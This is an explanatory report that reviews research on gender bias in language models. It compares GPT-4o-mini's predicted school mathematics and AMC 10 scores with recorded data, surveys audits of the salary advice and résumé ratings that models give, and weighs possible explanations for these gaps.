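GPT-4o-mini predicts higher school mathematics scores for girls than for boys, which matches the direction of the gap in teachers' grades but not in most large tests. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo write that this prediction agrees with real-world data, and they cite O'Dea and colleagues' study of grades. But that study also analysed the standardised test scores of 15-year-olds in many countries, and girls averaged higher on those tests only in subjects other than science and mathematics. The prompt did not specify the kind of score or the students' age and country, although girls' lead in grades is clear mainly among older students in North America.

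The size of the predicted gap is close to the recorded one. These are the girls' predicted leads as a percentage of the boys' average, for both sets of answers in the paper:

| Names | Main results | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Chinese | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Indian | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Hispanic | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| White | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| All five groups | 1.6% | 3.0% |

In teachers' grades, girls lead by 3.4 percent in mathematics and by 3.1 percent in science and mathematics combined. O'Dea and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.2 percent for the combined figure. Both of the model's overall leads fall inside that interval, but it is so wide that this is not a demanding test.

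The same data can't show whether the gap really is larger for White students than for Thai students. Of the North American studies that O'Dea and colleagues collected, 43 percent did not report students' race, and only 1 percent covered mainly Hispanic students.

The overall level of the predicted scores looks plausible for American grades. Most of the model's averages are in the 80s, which is a B at many schools. The average US high-school grade across all subjects in 2019 was also roughly a B.

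### The AMC 10

The competition predictions are much less accurate. Since 2002 the AMC 10 has had two versions, A and B, which students take on different days. The table combines the figures for 2000 with those from MAA's *AMC 10/12 Grand Statistics* for 2002 and *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results*, which also cover version B. It also includes some of the models' predictions.

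| | Girls' average | Boys' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, 2000 | 60.8 | 67.5 | Boys ahead by 6.7 |
| Recorded, 2002, version A | 66.5 | 70.4 | Boys ahead by 3.9 |
| Recorded, 2002, version B | 72.2 | 77.5 | Boys ahead by 5.3 |
| Recorded, 2011, version A | 62.2 | 73.0 | Boys ahead by 10.8 |
| Recorded, 2011, version B | 66.7 | 75.9 | Boys ahead by 9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, White names | 134.9 | 133.9 | Girls ahead by 1.0 |
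| GPT-4o-mini, Hispanic names | 123.2 | 122.9 | Girls ahead by 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Indian names | 127.4 | 128.4 | Boys ahead by 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2, White names | 91.5 | 94.7 | Boys ahead by 3.2 |

Boys had higher average scores in all five recorded contests, but GPT-4o-mini predicted higher scores for girls among students with White and Hispanic names. The MAA does not publish these averages by ethnic group, so one group could differ from the rest. The predicted leads for girls are also not significant in the second set of answers. GPT-4o-mini was more clearly wrong about the size of the gap, predicting almost none over all five ethnic groups when the recorded gap was between 4 and 11 points. Llama 3.2 came closer to the recorded gap for White names.

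GPT-4o-mini overestimates scores by far more than any of these gaps. Its predicted averages for the ten groups run from 113 to 136 points. The recorded averages for all participants were between 64 and 75 in the contests above, and about 57 on both versions in 2025, according to the tutoring company Pengi's *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds*. The predictions are therefore 50 to 70 points too high on average. Most students never enter the AMC 10 and would probably score lower than those who do, so the error for a student picked at random is likely to be even larger.

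These predictions are unrealistically high compared with the thresholds for awards. *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards*, published by Areteem, a company that sells preparation courses, lists the thresholds for 2020 to 2025. In each of those years, a score of 105 was enough to qualify for the AIME, the invitational exam that follows the AMC. By the model's predictions, the average student in each of its ten groups would have qualified. On version A in 2025, the cutoff was 112.5 points for the top 5 percent of participants and 136.5 for the top 1 percent. The model placed the average Thai student near the first cutoff and the average Chinese student near the second.

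### Why the predictions are so high

GPT-4o-mini seems to have given much the same answer to both mathematics questions. Its predictions average 84.6 out of 100 for school mathematics and 126.8 out of 150, or 84.5 percent, for the AMC 10. In the second set of answers, the averages are 83.7 and 83.0 percent. A score of about 84 percent is ordinary at school but exceptional on the AMC 10, so the model apparently adjusted for the number of points but not for the difficulty of the contest. Llama 3.2's averages for boys, between 85 and 95, would also be unremarkable as marks out of 100.

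Other evidence suggests that models are bad at judging difficulty when simply asked for a number. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to estimate the share of students who got each of 631 multiple-choice questions right. The questions came from NAEP, the US national assessment, which publishes the real shares. The correlation between the estimated and real shares was close to zero for every model, ranging from −0.14 to 0.14. GPT-4o, the larger counterpart of GPT-4o-mini, did hardly better, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.15.

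Models' training text may raise the predicted scores further. People who discuss their AMC scores online have probably done well, and websites about the contest focus on the scores needed for awards. This would make high numbers common after the words "AMC 10", but no one has tested whether it explains the predictions.

### When a narrow spread is a mistake

Predictions should differ less than real results do. If a model has only a student's gender to go on, its best prediction is the average for that gender, and all girls should get the same number. For predictions that are right on average,

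variance of real scores = variance of predictions + variance of errors.

Girls lead boys by 0.13 standard deviations in teachers' mathematics grades. The best predictions from gender alone would therefore be only 0.065 standard deviations above the overall average for girls and the same distance below it for boys, leaving nearly all of the variation in grades unexplained.

A narrow spread becomes a mistake when someone treats the predicted scores as a realistic class. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not report how much the scores varied within a group, but their significance tests allow a rough estimate. For Hispanic names, a gap of 0.3 points on the AMC 10 was significant at the 5 percent level, so its standard error was at most about 0.18 after allowing for rounding. If the 2,500 full names for each gender counted as separate observations, the standard deviation of the predictions was at most

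0.18 / √(2/2500) = 6.4 points.

The spread among the real ninth-graders whom Ellison and Swanson studied was about 16 points on the AMC 12, which has a similar scale. A class with the model's scores would have far too few weak students, and too few who score very differently from their classmates.

When predicted scores vary too little within each gender, even a gender gap of the right size makes gender look more closely tied to mathematics scores than it is. Suppose a model predicts a 2-point lead for girls, and the predicted scores within each gender have a standard deviation of 3. Gender then accounts for 10 percent of the variance in the predictions. In real grades, with a d of 0.13, it accounts for about 0.4 percent.

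Research on opinion surveys has found exaggerations of this kind. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a 2026 comparison of simulated and real survey answers, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent. These attitudes are closely tied to people's identities, so the exaggeration may well be smaller for mathematics scores.

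### Models that take the test as students

Researchers can also tell a model to answer the test questions as a student would, instead of asking it to predict a score. Test developers want simulated students because trying out new questions on real ones is slow and expensive. The simulated scores are usually too high and too similar, but for a different reason than in the names experiment. A model that can solve the questions tends to solve them whatever student it is supposed to be. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox.

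Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had taken reading tests. They gave the models a prompt describing a typical fifth-grader and noting that the student might not always answer correctly. The pupils got 69 percent of the questions right on average, while the models got between 96 percent (GPT-4o-mini) and 99 percent.

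Balog and Bakken also measured how far each set of scores was from the real distribution, with zero meaning the distributions were identical. The distance was 0.006 for a second group of real pupils and between 0.63 and 0.77 for the models. Random guessing, at 0.52, was closer to the real pupils than any model, because guessing at least produces a range of scores. More capable models generally did worse, so better models alone are unlikely to fix the problem. Limiting how much of the text a model could use when answering brought its results closer to the pupils'.

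The same difficulty appears in mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) placed 11 models on the same ability scale as American students. Told to act as an average student, Llama 3.1 70B still scored at the 97th or 98th percentile in mathematics in grades 4, 8 and 12. The instruction lowered other models' scores too far. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from above the 99th percentile to the 19th in grade 4. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the average in grades 4 and 12 but fell to the 12th percentile in grade 8. No combination of model and prompt worked for all grades and both subjects.

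Simulated students can still be useful for ranking questions by difficulty, even if their scores are too high or too low overall. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-3.5's estimates of difficulty had a correlation of 0.83 with the real values, but a typical error of 1.9 on a scale where the questions ranged only from −2 to 2. A correlation can be high despite large errors because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change it.

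This matters for the results by gender that Acquaye and colleagues report. They told models to answer the NAEP questions as students at four levels of ability, in proportions similar to those among American students, and gave some of these students names. For one small Google model, they compared the simulated success rates on each question with those of real girls and boys:

| Correlation with real success rates | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
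|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Boys | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The simulation identified which questions are hard about equally well for girls and for boys. But the correlations don't show whether the simulated gender gap had the right direction or size, because they would be exactly the same if simulated girls had scored 10 percentage points too high on every question.

Names made the simulation more accurate. In a simulated class of 50, the correlation for grade 4 was 0.72 when students had a variety of names and 0.62 when they had no identifier. But meaningless student numbers also raised it, to 0.66, so at least part of the benefit may be unrelated to gender or ethnicity. Acquaye and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rest came from stereotypes or from more specific prompts.

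Information about what a student can do helps much more. Zhou and colleagues simulated 536 students on a test of subtracting fractions and listed which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each student had mastered. For one Google model, the correlation between estimated and real question difficulty rose from 0.24 without these lists to 0.86 with randomly chosen skills, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of real students. The lists supplied differences between students that the model had not produced without them. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which a demographic description had little effect on how models answered test questions. So a name may change the score a model predicts for a student without much changing how the model answers when it plays that student.

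### Favouring a group, misjudging a group and misjudging individuals

People use the word "bias" for three faults in predictions. A model favours a group if changing only the student's gender changes the prediction. It is wrong about a group if its average prediction for the group differs from the group's average result. It is wrong about individuals if its predictions do not show which students within a group will do better than others.

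An invented class of four students shows that each fault can occur alone. The students have taken a test, and three models predict their year-end grades. As in much of the real data, the girls get better grades than boys with the same test score.

| Student | Test | Real grade | Model A: test score plus 2 for girls, minus 2 for boys | Model B: test score plus 10 | Model C: always 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
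| Emma | 58 | 60 | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Olivia | 78 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 70 |
| Jack | 62 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 70 |
| Liam | 82 | 80 | 80 | 92 | 70 |

Model A predicts every grade correctly, but it favours girls, since it would predict 4 more points for Jack if his name were Emma. Model B does not use gender and ranks the students correctly within each group, but it predicts averages of 78 for girls and 82 for boys when both groups average 70. Model C also does not use gender and gets both averages right, but it predicts the same grade for Emma and Olivia, whose actual grades are 20 points apart.

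A name-substitution audit can detect favouritism without any real results. Checking whether a model is wrong about a group requires the group's recorded average, and checking whether it is wrong about individuals requires each student's own result. GPT-4o-mini's school predictions favour girls, but they are not clearly wrong about girls as a group if the scores are grades. Its AMC 10 predictions barely differ between girls and boys overall, and they are badly wrong about both. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's students are invented, so there are no individual results to check, but a model given only names cannot tell a strong student from a weak one with the same name.

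Giving a model more information about a person does not necessarily make its predictions about that person accurate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews research on "digital twins", models that are given detailed information about a real person and then answer questions as that person. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged about 0.2, or 4 percent of the variance. In related work, twins reproduced the average effects of experiments but were little help in identifying which people differed from the average. So even if a model's predictions for girls and boys matched the published averages perfectly, a school would have to test it against individual students' results before using it to find those who need help.

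## What pay language models suggest for women and men

Researchers can check whether a model suggests the same pay for two people who differ only in gender, though they have no recorded result to compare the suggested pay with. Born and colleagues ran this check in 2026 with 86,000 queries about candidates with identical qualifications. In the main comparison, all four models suggested that men ask for more pay than women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

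### Salary advice from recent models

Born and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI coaching tool. The candidates stated their gender, were 35 or 45, and worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. The recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average.

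The second experiment signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. The researchers sent 20,000 queries to each of the four models, which also included OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had registered their hypotheses in advance.

Over all four models, the average gap in the second experiment was $5,820, but Born and colleagues warn against relying on this figure because it depends so much on how the models are weighted. The published numbers show how much. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the average is close to a plain mean of four gaps:

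(1,594 + 15,915 + GPT's gap + Gemini's gap) / 4 = 5,820.

The gaps for GPT and Gemini must therefore add up to about $5,771. Without Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average gap falls by more than half, to about $2,455. Weighting the models by number of users would give another result. The gap had the same direction in every model, so its direction is much better established than its size.

The models suggested higher pay for men, by between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations of each model's answers. The smallest of these gaps is about as large as the gender gaps in mathematics grades and PISA scores, and the largest is four times that. The comparison is limited because real students differ in what they know, while these candidates differed only in their names and pronouns.

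The models also suggested a wider salary range for men. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues take this to mean that men had more room to negotiate. Part of the difference may reflect the higher target salaries for men, since a range of 15 percent either way is wider in dollars on a larger salary.

### Different priorities for women and men

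Pay was only part of the advice. In the second experiment, the models also ranked 25 things that a candidate could negotiate, from the most important to the least. Ten of them ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, and only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. These are some of the largest differences:

| Higher priority for women | Odds ratio | Higher priority for men | Odds ratio |
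|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or other equity | 1.64 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Help with relocation | 1.59 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance pay | 1.37 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 1.33 |

An odds ratio compares the odds that an item ranked highly for one gender with the odds for the other. If remote work was a high priority in half of the answers for men (odds of 1 to 1), an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it was a high priority in about 70 percent of the answers for women.

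The open-ended answers in the first experiment showed a similar pattern. Standard items such as health insurance and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both genders, but 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. These percentages don't show how often each item came up, so a very uneven split may be based on only a few answers.

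Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 items with the traditional role of breadwinner or caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (rank correlation 0.71), even though the prompts did not mention children or family.

This kind of advice is harder to notice than a pay gap. An employer can compare what its male and female staff earn, but a woman advised to ask for flexible hours does not see the advice a man would have received. Each suggestion may also be sensible for her. Born and colleagues used American jobs and prompts and did not study whether people follow the advice, so its effect on real careers is unknown.

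### Earlier studies of suggested pay

Studies of older models mostly found smaller gaps. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Meta's first LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off and give the average pay for each job. They varied the friend's pronouns and the country to which the friend might have to return. They worded the prompt three ways and repeated each version 50 times, which gave 6,000 answers per model.

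ChatGPT's pay estimates were nearly equal for women and men. The prompt had 20 versions, one for each of 19 countries and one without a country. ChatGPT's median estimate was lower for women in eight versions, higher in seven and the same in five. LLaMA's was lower for women in 13 and higher in six. Salinas and colleagues found less inequality in both models' estimates than in US labour statistics for the same job titles.

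Although their pay estimates for women and men were equal, both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often to women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often to men. A study that measured only pay estimates for a fixed job would not detect this difference.

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary, changing the candidate's first name while keeping the job the same. They used more than 750,000 prompts and 320 first names, with 40 names for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups.

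When the prompt gave only a name and one of 28 occupations, GPT-3.5's pay suggestions differed significantly by gender in just four occupations, with higher pay for women in three. Llama 3 suggested lower pay for women in 11 occupations and higher pay in one. Nghiem and colleagues then added short biographies from which they had removed all signs of gender. Most occupations now had a significant gap, nearly always with lower pay for women. The gaps averaged only 0.7 percent in GPT-3.5 and 1.2 percent in Llama 3, and the largest was 1.8 percent.

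More gaps were statistically significant when the prompts included a biography, probably because each occupation had 20 biographies. That gave 20 times as many prompts per model, enough to detect much smaller differences. In Llama 3, the significant gaps were on average three times as large without a biography, at 3.75 percent.

### Whether the employee or the employer asks

The gap can also depend on which side of the negotiation asks the question. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, tested this with 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT. The candidate was a recent graduate about to join Google as a programme manager. Geiger and colleagues varied the pronouns, the university and the degree subject, and wrote half of the prompts as the graduate and half as the hiring manager. The average differences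 between "he" and "she" were:

| Version | Graduate asks | Hiring manager asks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | $847 more for "he" | $331 more for "he"* |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | $783 more for "he" | $339 more for "she"* |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $1,324 more for "he" | $132 more for "he"* |
| GPT-4o | $809 more for "he" | $551 more for "she"* |

An asterisk marks differences that were not significant at the study's threshold, which was 100 times stricter than usual and was also corrected for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5 percent level, both differences in favour of "she" would be significant.

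All four versions advised men to ask for about $1,000 more than women, or 1 percent of the salary, but did not advise employers to offer men more. If the only cause were a belief that women's work is worth less, we would expect a gap in the advice to employers too. But employer offers are not equal for every model and prompt. Nghiem and colleagues found lower offers for women when the model acted as the employer.

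Other changes to the prompt affected the suggested pay more than gender did. Graduates got higher suggestions than hiring managers from every version, with average differences of $4,321 to $22,907. In both versions of GPT-3.5, women who stated their pronouns also got suggestions over $2,300 higher than candidates who did not mention pronouns. Part of the apparent effect of gender may therefore come from the unusual sentence used to reveal it.

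Telling a model a candidate's previous salary can remove most of the gap. In the names audit *What's in a Name?*, Salinas and colleagues asked models for an initial salary offer for a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. Some prompts included the candidate's previous salary, which served the same purpose as the bicycle's market value. But if a woman's previous employer underpaid her, a model that bases its offer on her old salary will pass the gap on to her next job.

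### How models score women's applications

Most studies find that language models rate women as stronger candidates than men, which makes the lower pay they suggest for women harder to explain. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 made-up résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions and assigned a name at random. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men with similar qualifications.

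The size of this lead depended on race. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The gender gap was 0.22 points among White applicants and 0.68 among Black applicants, about three times as large. Averaging over both races hides the clear disadvantage for Black men.

Such small differences can still affect who gets a job. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would be hired. Compared with similar White men, White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to be hired, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

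GPT-3.5's most common scores were multiples of five, which helps explain this. The lead of 0.22 points probably means that a few women scored a whole step higher than a man would have, while most scored the same. If every increase was five points, about 4.5 percent of White women scored higher. About a third of these increases would have to be from 75 to 80 to produce the 1.4-percentage-point difference in hiring.

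Later studies mostly found bias in the same direction. The 2025 journal version of *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* tested several models, including GPT-4o. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers report that leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. In eight of the ten, the bias did not depend on the content of the résumé.

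Another design makes the model choose between two candidates. Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* used pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the genders. Gender has made no difference if a model chooses the better CV both times, but if it chooses the woman both times, the choice cannot be due to the CV. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports that nearly all of the 22 models in that study preferred women across 70 professions.

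The preference for women may be specific to newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 13 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while every model from 2024 or later either favoured women or showed no gap. An and colleagues, however, found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The two studies used different résumés, one asked for a score and the other for a decision, and they may have used different versions of the model. Because the result for GPT-3.5 depends on the test, the apparent change over time depends partly on which test one uses as the starting point.

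Software can also rank résumés without asking a model for an opinion. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) treated screening as a search for the résumés that best match a job description. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the tools favoured women's names 11 percent of the time. They did not necessarily favour men's names the rest of the time, because some comparisons may have shown no preference. Still, the result is very different from those of studies that ask a chatbot.

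One possible reason is that chatbots have had extra training in how to respond to people, while a search system relies more directly on associations in its training text. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the direction of the bias also depends on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job advertisement. An employer therefore cannot assume that a screening tool favours women just because the same company's chatbot does.

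### Higher ratings and lower pay in the same models

GPT-4o-mini predicted higher school mathematics scores for girls than for boys but suggested slightly lower pay for girls as research assistants. Studies of adults have found similar combinations. The clearest case is *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 with 120 real résumés from 24 fields. It asked the models separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much pay to offer.

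Overall, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women's qualifications higher. Yet all but two of the seven models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, offered women less pay on average. The largest gap was in consulting, where the French model Mistral, given one version of the prompt, offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all fields, the gap was under 3 cents.

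The researchers asked about pay separately from hiring, for every name with every résumé, and each pay question stated that the manager was already keen to hire the candidate. Lower average pay for women therefore can't be explained by which candidates the models chose to hire. If the models had set pay only for the people they hired, and had hired more women with weaker résumés, women's average pay could have been lower without any bias in pay.

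They also tried two changes to the prompt: asking the models to explain their answers, and stating that the company valued diversity and fairness. Neither consistently reduced the gender gaps, and asking for an explanation made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone.

Nghiem and colleagues found a similar contrast using a different kind of assessment. When GPT-3.5 had to pick one of eight candidates who differed in race and gender, it chose White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. When the models proposed salaries based on biographies, GPT-3.5 offered White women significantly less than White men in 19 of 28 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 16. The contrast does not extend to Black, Hispanic and Asian women, who were almost never the models' most frequent choice and also received many lower salary offers.

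*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) has the test closest to a school setting, because it includes marking. Models were given 1,800 multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects, including high-school mathematics, along with an answer from a user who said they were female or male. The model had to say whether the answer was correct. Wherever acceptance rates for women and men differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, including when the answers were wrong.

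That result changes how to read a higher assessment, because a marker who accepts more wrong answers from women is more lenient towards them, not better at recognising what they know. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that the models may be more agreeable towards people from groups that often face stereotypes. If so, a model could accept a mistake from a girl that it would have marked wrong for a boy, and she would lose the chance to correct it.

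They then asked the same models, including GPT-4o-mini, what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in Denver. In many cases the suggestions for women were substantially lower. Across all comparisons, which also covered ethnicity and migration status, 111 of 400 showed a significant difference. This shows that the models' salary advice is sensitive to personal details, but the researchers do not give a separate count for gender, so it is unclear how often the suggestions were lower for women.

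By contrast, telling a model to answer the questions as a man or a woman made almost no difference, which is in line with the research on simulated students. GPT-4o-mini got 35 percent of the mathematics questions right as a man and 36 percent as a woman.

For newer models, the evidence on ratings and on pay comes mainly from separate experiments, but one model appears in both. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without a significant preference for women in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, also had the smallest pay gap in Born and colleagues' study. This may well be a coincidence, since it is only one model, but it would fit the idea that gender affects some models' outputs less, whichever group benefits.

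### Comparison with people

The gaps in the older models are much smaller than recorded pay gaps. According to a figure cited in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, US women working full time in 2024 were paid 84 cents for every dollar paid to a man. Part of that gap arises because women and men do different jobs, so Nghiem and colleagues compared pay within 16 occupations, using US census data for 2022. The median gender gap averaged 13 percent, and women earned more in only three occupations. The models' average gaps for the same occupations were 1 percent or less.

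Claude Sonnet 4.6 may come closer to the recorded gap. The $15,915 difference between the pay it suggests for women and men would be 8 percent of a $200,000 salary, or 13 percent of a $122,000 salary.

But a smaller gap does not show that a model treats women more fairly than employers do. Workers in the same occupation differ in experience, hours and employer, all of which affect pay, while the candidates in the experiments were identical. A fair model would have no gap, even if such differences explained the entire recorded gap of 13 percent. Recent graduates in similar jobs would be a better comparison for the students in the name experiment, because their careers have had little time to diverge. Neither US figure separates recent graduates from older workers.

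Experiments in which people judge identical applications avoid this problem. In the best-known one, from 2012, Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked scientists to assess a student's job application that had either a man's or a woman's name. The scientists rated the applicant with a woman's name as less competent and less hireable, and offered her lower pay.

Other evidence on human employers is less consistent. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women received fewer callbacks than men with equivalent résumés. But Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant difference in callbacks between men and women applying for sales jobs.

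Like the scientists, the models suggest lower pay for women, but in most studies they do not rate women as less competent. This makes the lower pay harder to explain. A scientist who thinks a woman is less competent has a reason, however mistaken, to offer her less, but that reason cannot explain why a model would rate a woman higher and still suggest lower pay.

How the questions were asked may partly explain the difference. The scientists judged the quality and pay of the same applicant, so a high rating with a low offer would have looked inconsistent. In most of the model experiments, researchers asked about quality and pay in separate prompts, so the model did not have its answer about quality when it suggested a salary.

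## Why a model can rate girls higher and suggest paying them less

A model can predict higher scores for girls and suggest lower pay for them because it produces the two numbers separately. When GPT-4o-mini suggested an hourly rate for a girl in Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's experiment, the prompt did not include her predicted score, so the rate did not have to reflect it.

Across ethnic groups, suggested pay does tend to rise with predicted scores. Among boys, Chinese names have the highest predicted school scores and suggested pay, and Thai names have the lowest. A straight line fitted to the five groups' averages rises by about 33 cents an hour for each extra point in predicted school mathematics scores. Girls' predicted scores are 1.4 points higher than boys' on average, so by the same line their suggested pay would be about 44 cents an hour higher, but it is 28 cents lower.

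Five averages are too few to give a precise slope, but they suggest that the model's answers contain some link between mathematics and pay. An explanation has to account for why the pattern holds for ethnicity but not for gender.

### What each explanation predicts

There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

- The model repeats two real patterns: girls get better grades, and women earn less.
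- It repeats stereotypes from its training text, such as the diligent girl and the man who supports a family.
- Training against bias changes open judgements of merit more than it changes numbers such as pay.
- The model answers a request for advice with a description, so "suggest a salary" produces the pay that such a person typically gets.
- Names also signal age, social class and other traits, and these cause the gaps.

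GPT-4o-mini answered four questions, and the first three explanations make different predictions about them:

| | School mathematics | AMC 10 | Pay | CEO rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patterns | Girls ahead in grades, boys on most tests | Boys clearly ahead | Lower for girls | Lower for girls |
| Stereotypes | Girls ahead for diligence, or boys for talent | Boys ahead | Lower for girls | Lower for girls |
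| Training against bias | Equal, or girls ahead | Equal, or girls ahead | Lower for girls | Equal, or girls ahead |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of five groups | Girls ahead by 1.4 | Boys ahead by 0.06 | $0.28 lower for girls | Girls ahead by 0.2 |

Training against bias is the explanation that fits best, but it fits easily because it allows two outcomes in three of the columns. It also doesn't explain why girls with Chinese and Indian names got lower CEO ratings than boys.

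### Real patterns and stereotypes

Before running their experiment, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo used real-world data to predict that the model would give girls higher scores and suggest lower pay for them. The results matched their prediction, but the model's other answers poorly fit real patterns, such as boys scoring higher than girls on the AMC 10 and most chief executives being men.

A model learns both real patterns and stereotypes from text, so the two are hard to separate. An article about the pay gap and a novel in which the husband earns the money can teach it the same association. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies of much simpler programs that learn only from how words occur together in ordinary text. These programs also produced associations like those psychologists find in people.

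Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight chatbot models for such associations. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects. It assigned five of the seven science subjects to "boy", including mathematics, and five of the seven humanities subjects to "girl". The test's bias score adds the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts one:

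5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means that every word fits the stereotype. All eight models associated science with boys.

This supports the idea that models repeat stereotypes, but it makes girls' higher predicted scores harder to explain. A model that associated mathematics with boys would predict higher scores for boys. To explain those scores, the association between girls and diligence would have to be stronger when a prompt is about school. That is plausible, but Bai and colleagues did not test it or ask for students' scores.

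The evidence on pay fits stereotypes better. Born and colleagues found that the benefits models recommended to women were largely those people associate with caregivers. They acknowledge that the models may instead be predicting what women and men really prefer on average. Even so, the models apply a group's preferences to people who have said nothing about their own. Born and colleagues also cite research in which the difference in preferences shrank once people clearly saw how much pay they would give up over time for family-friendly benefits.

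A more specific prompt could help separate real patterns from stereotypes. A model that repeats real patterns should put girls ahead when asked for a teacher's grade in an American high school, and boys ahead when asked for a PISA score. A general stereotype about girls and mathematics would produce the same gap in both cases. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo asked only for "math scores", so their prompt cannot show whether the model would make this distinction.

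### Gender inside the model

Both explanations require a model to connect names with gender, and gender with jobs or school subjects. An and colleagues looked for connections between names and gender, and between gender and jobs, in the four open models they studied. They took nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and averaged the numbers that represented each word in 6,000 sentences. They then found the direction in which the pairs differed most.

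A name's position along this direction measures how feminine the model's representation of the name is. In Llama-3.1-8B, this measure alone identified a name's usual gender about 75 percent of the time, and using all the numbers that represent the name did no better.

The measure also changed with the job in the sentence, generally shifting toward feminine after a mention of a nurse and toward masculine after a mention of a comedian. The shift was smaller for names that nearly always belong to one gender. So a model does not process the name and the job independently, and the same name can have a different effect in a prompt about school than in one about a research assistant.

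These internal numbers don't reliably predict what a model will answer. An and colleagues compared the bias in the models' answers with the bias implied by the internal measure across 28 occupations. The rank correlation was 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. The measure missed bias in some occupations, such as nurse and journalist, and wrongly indicated it in others, such as physician and accountant. An and colleagues did not study marks or pay. Outsiders cannot examine GPT-4o-mini this way because OpenAI has not published its internal numbers.

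### Training against bias

After a model learns from text, companies train it further on people's ratings of its responses. This training makes the model less likely to make openly sexist statements, but it may not remove the associations behind them. Researchers call a model's bias implicit if it appears in indirect tasks, such as sorting words, but not when they ask the model about it directly. The term does not mean that the model has an unconscious mind.

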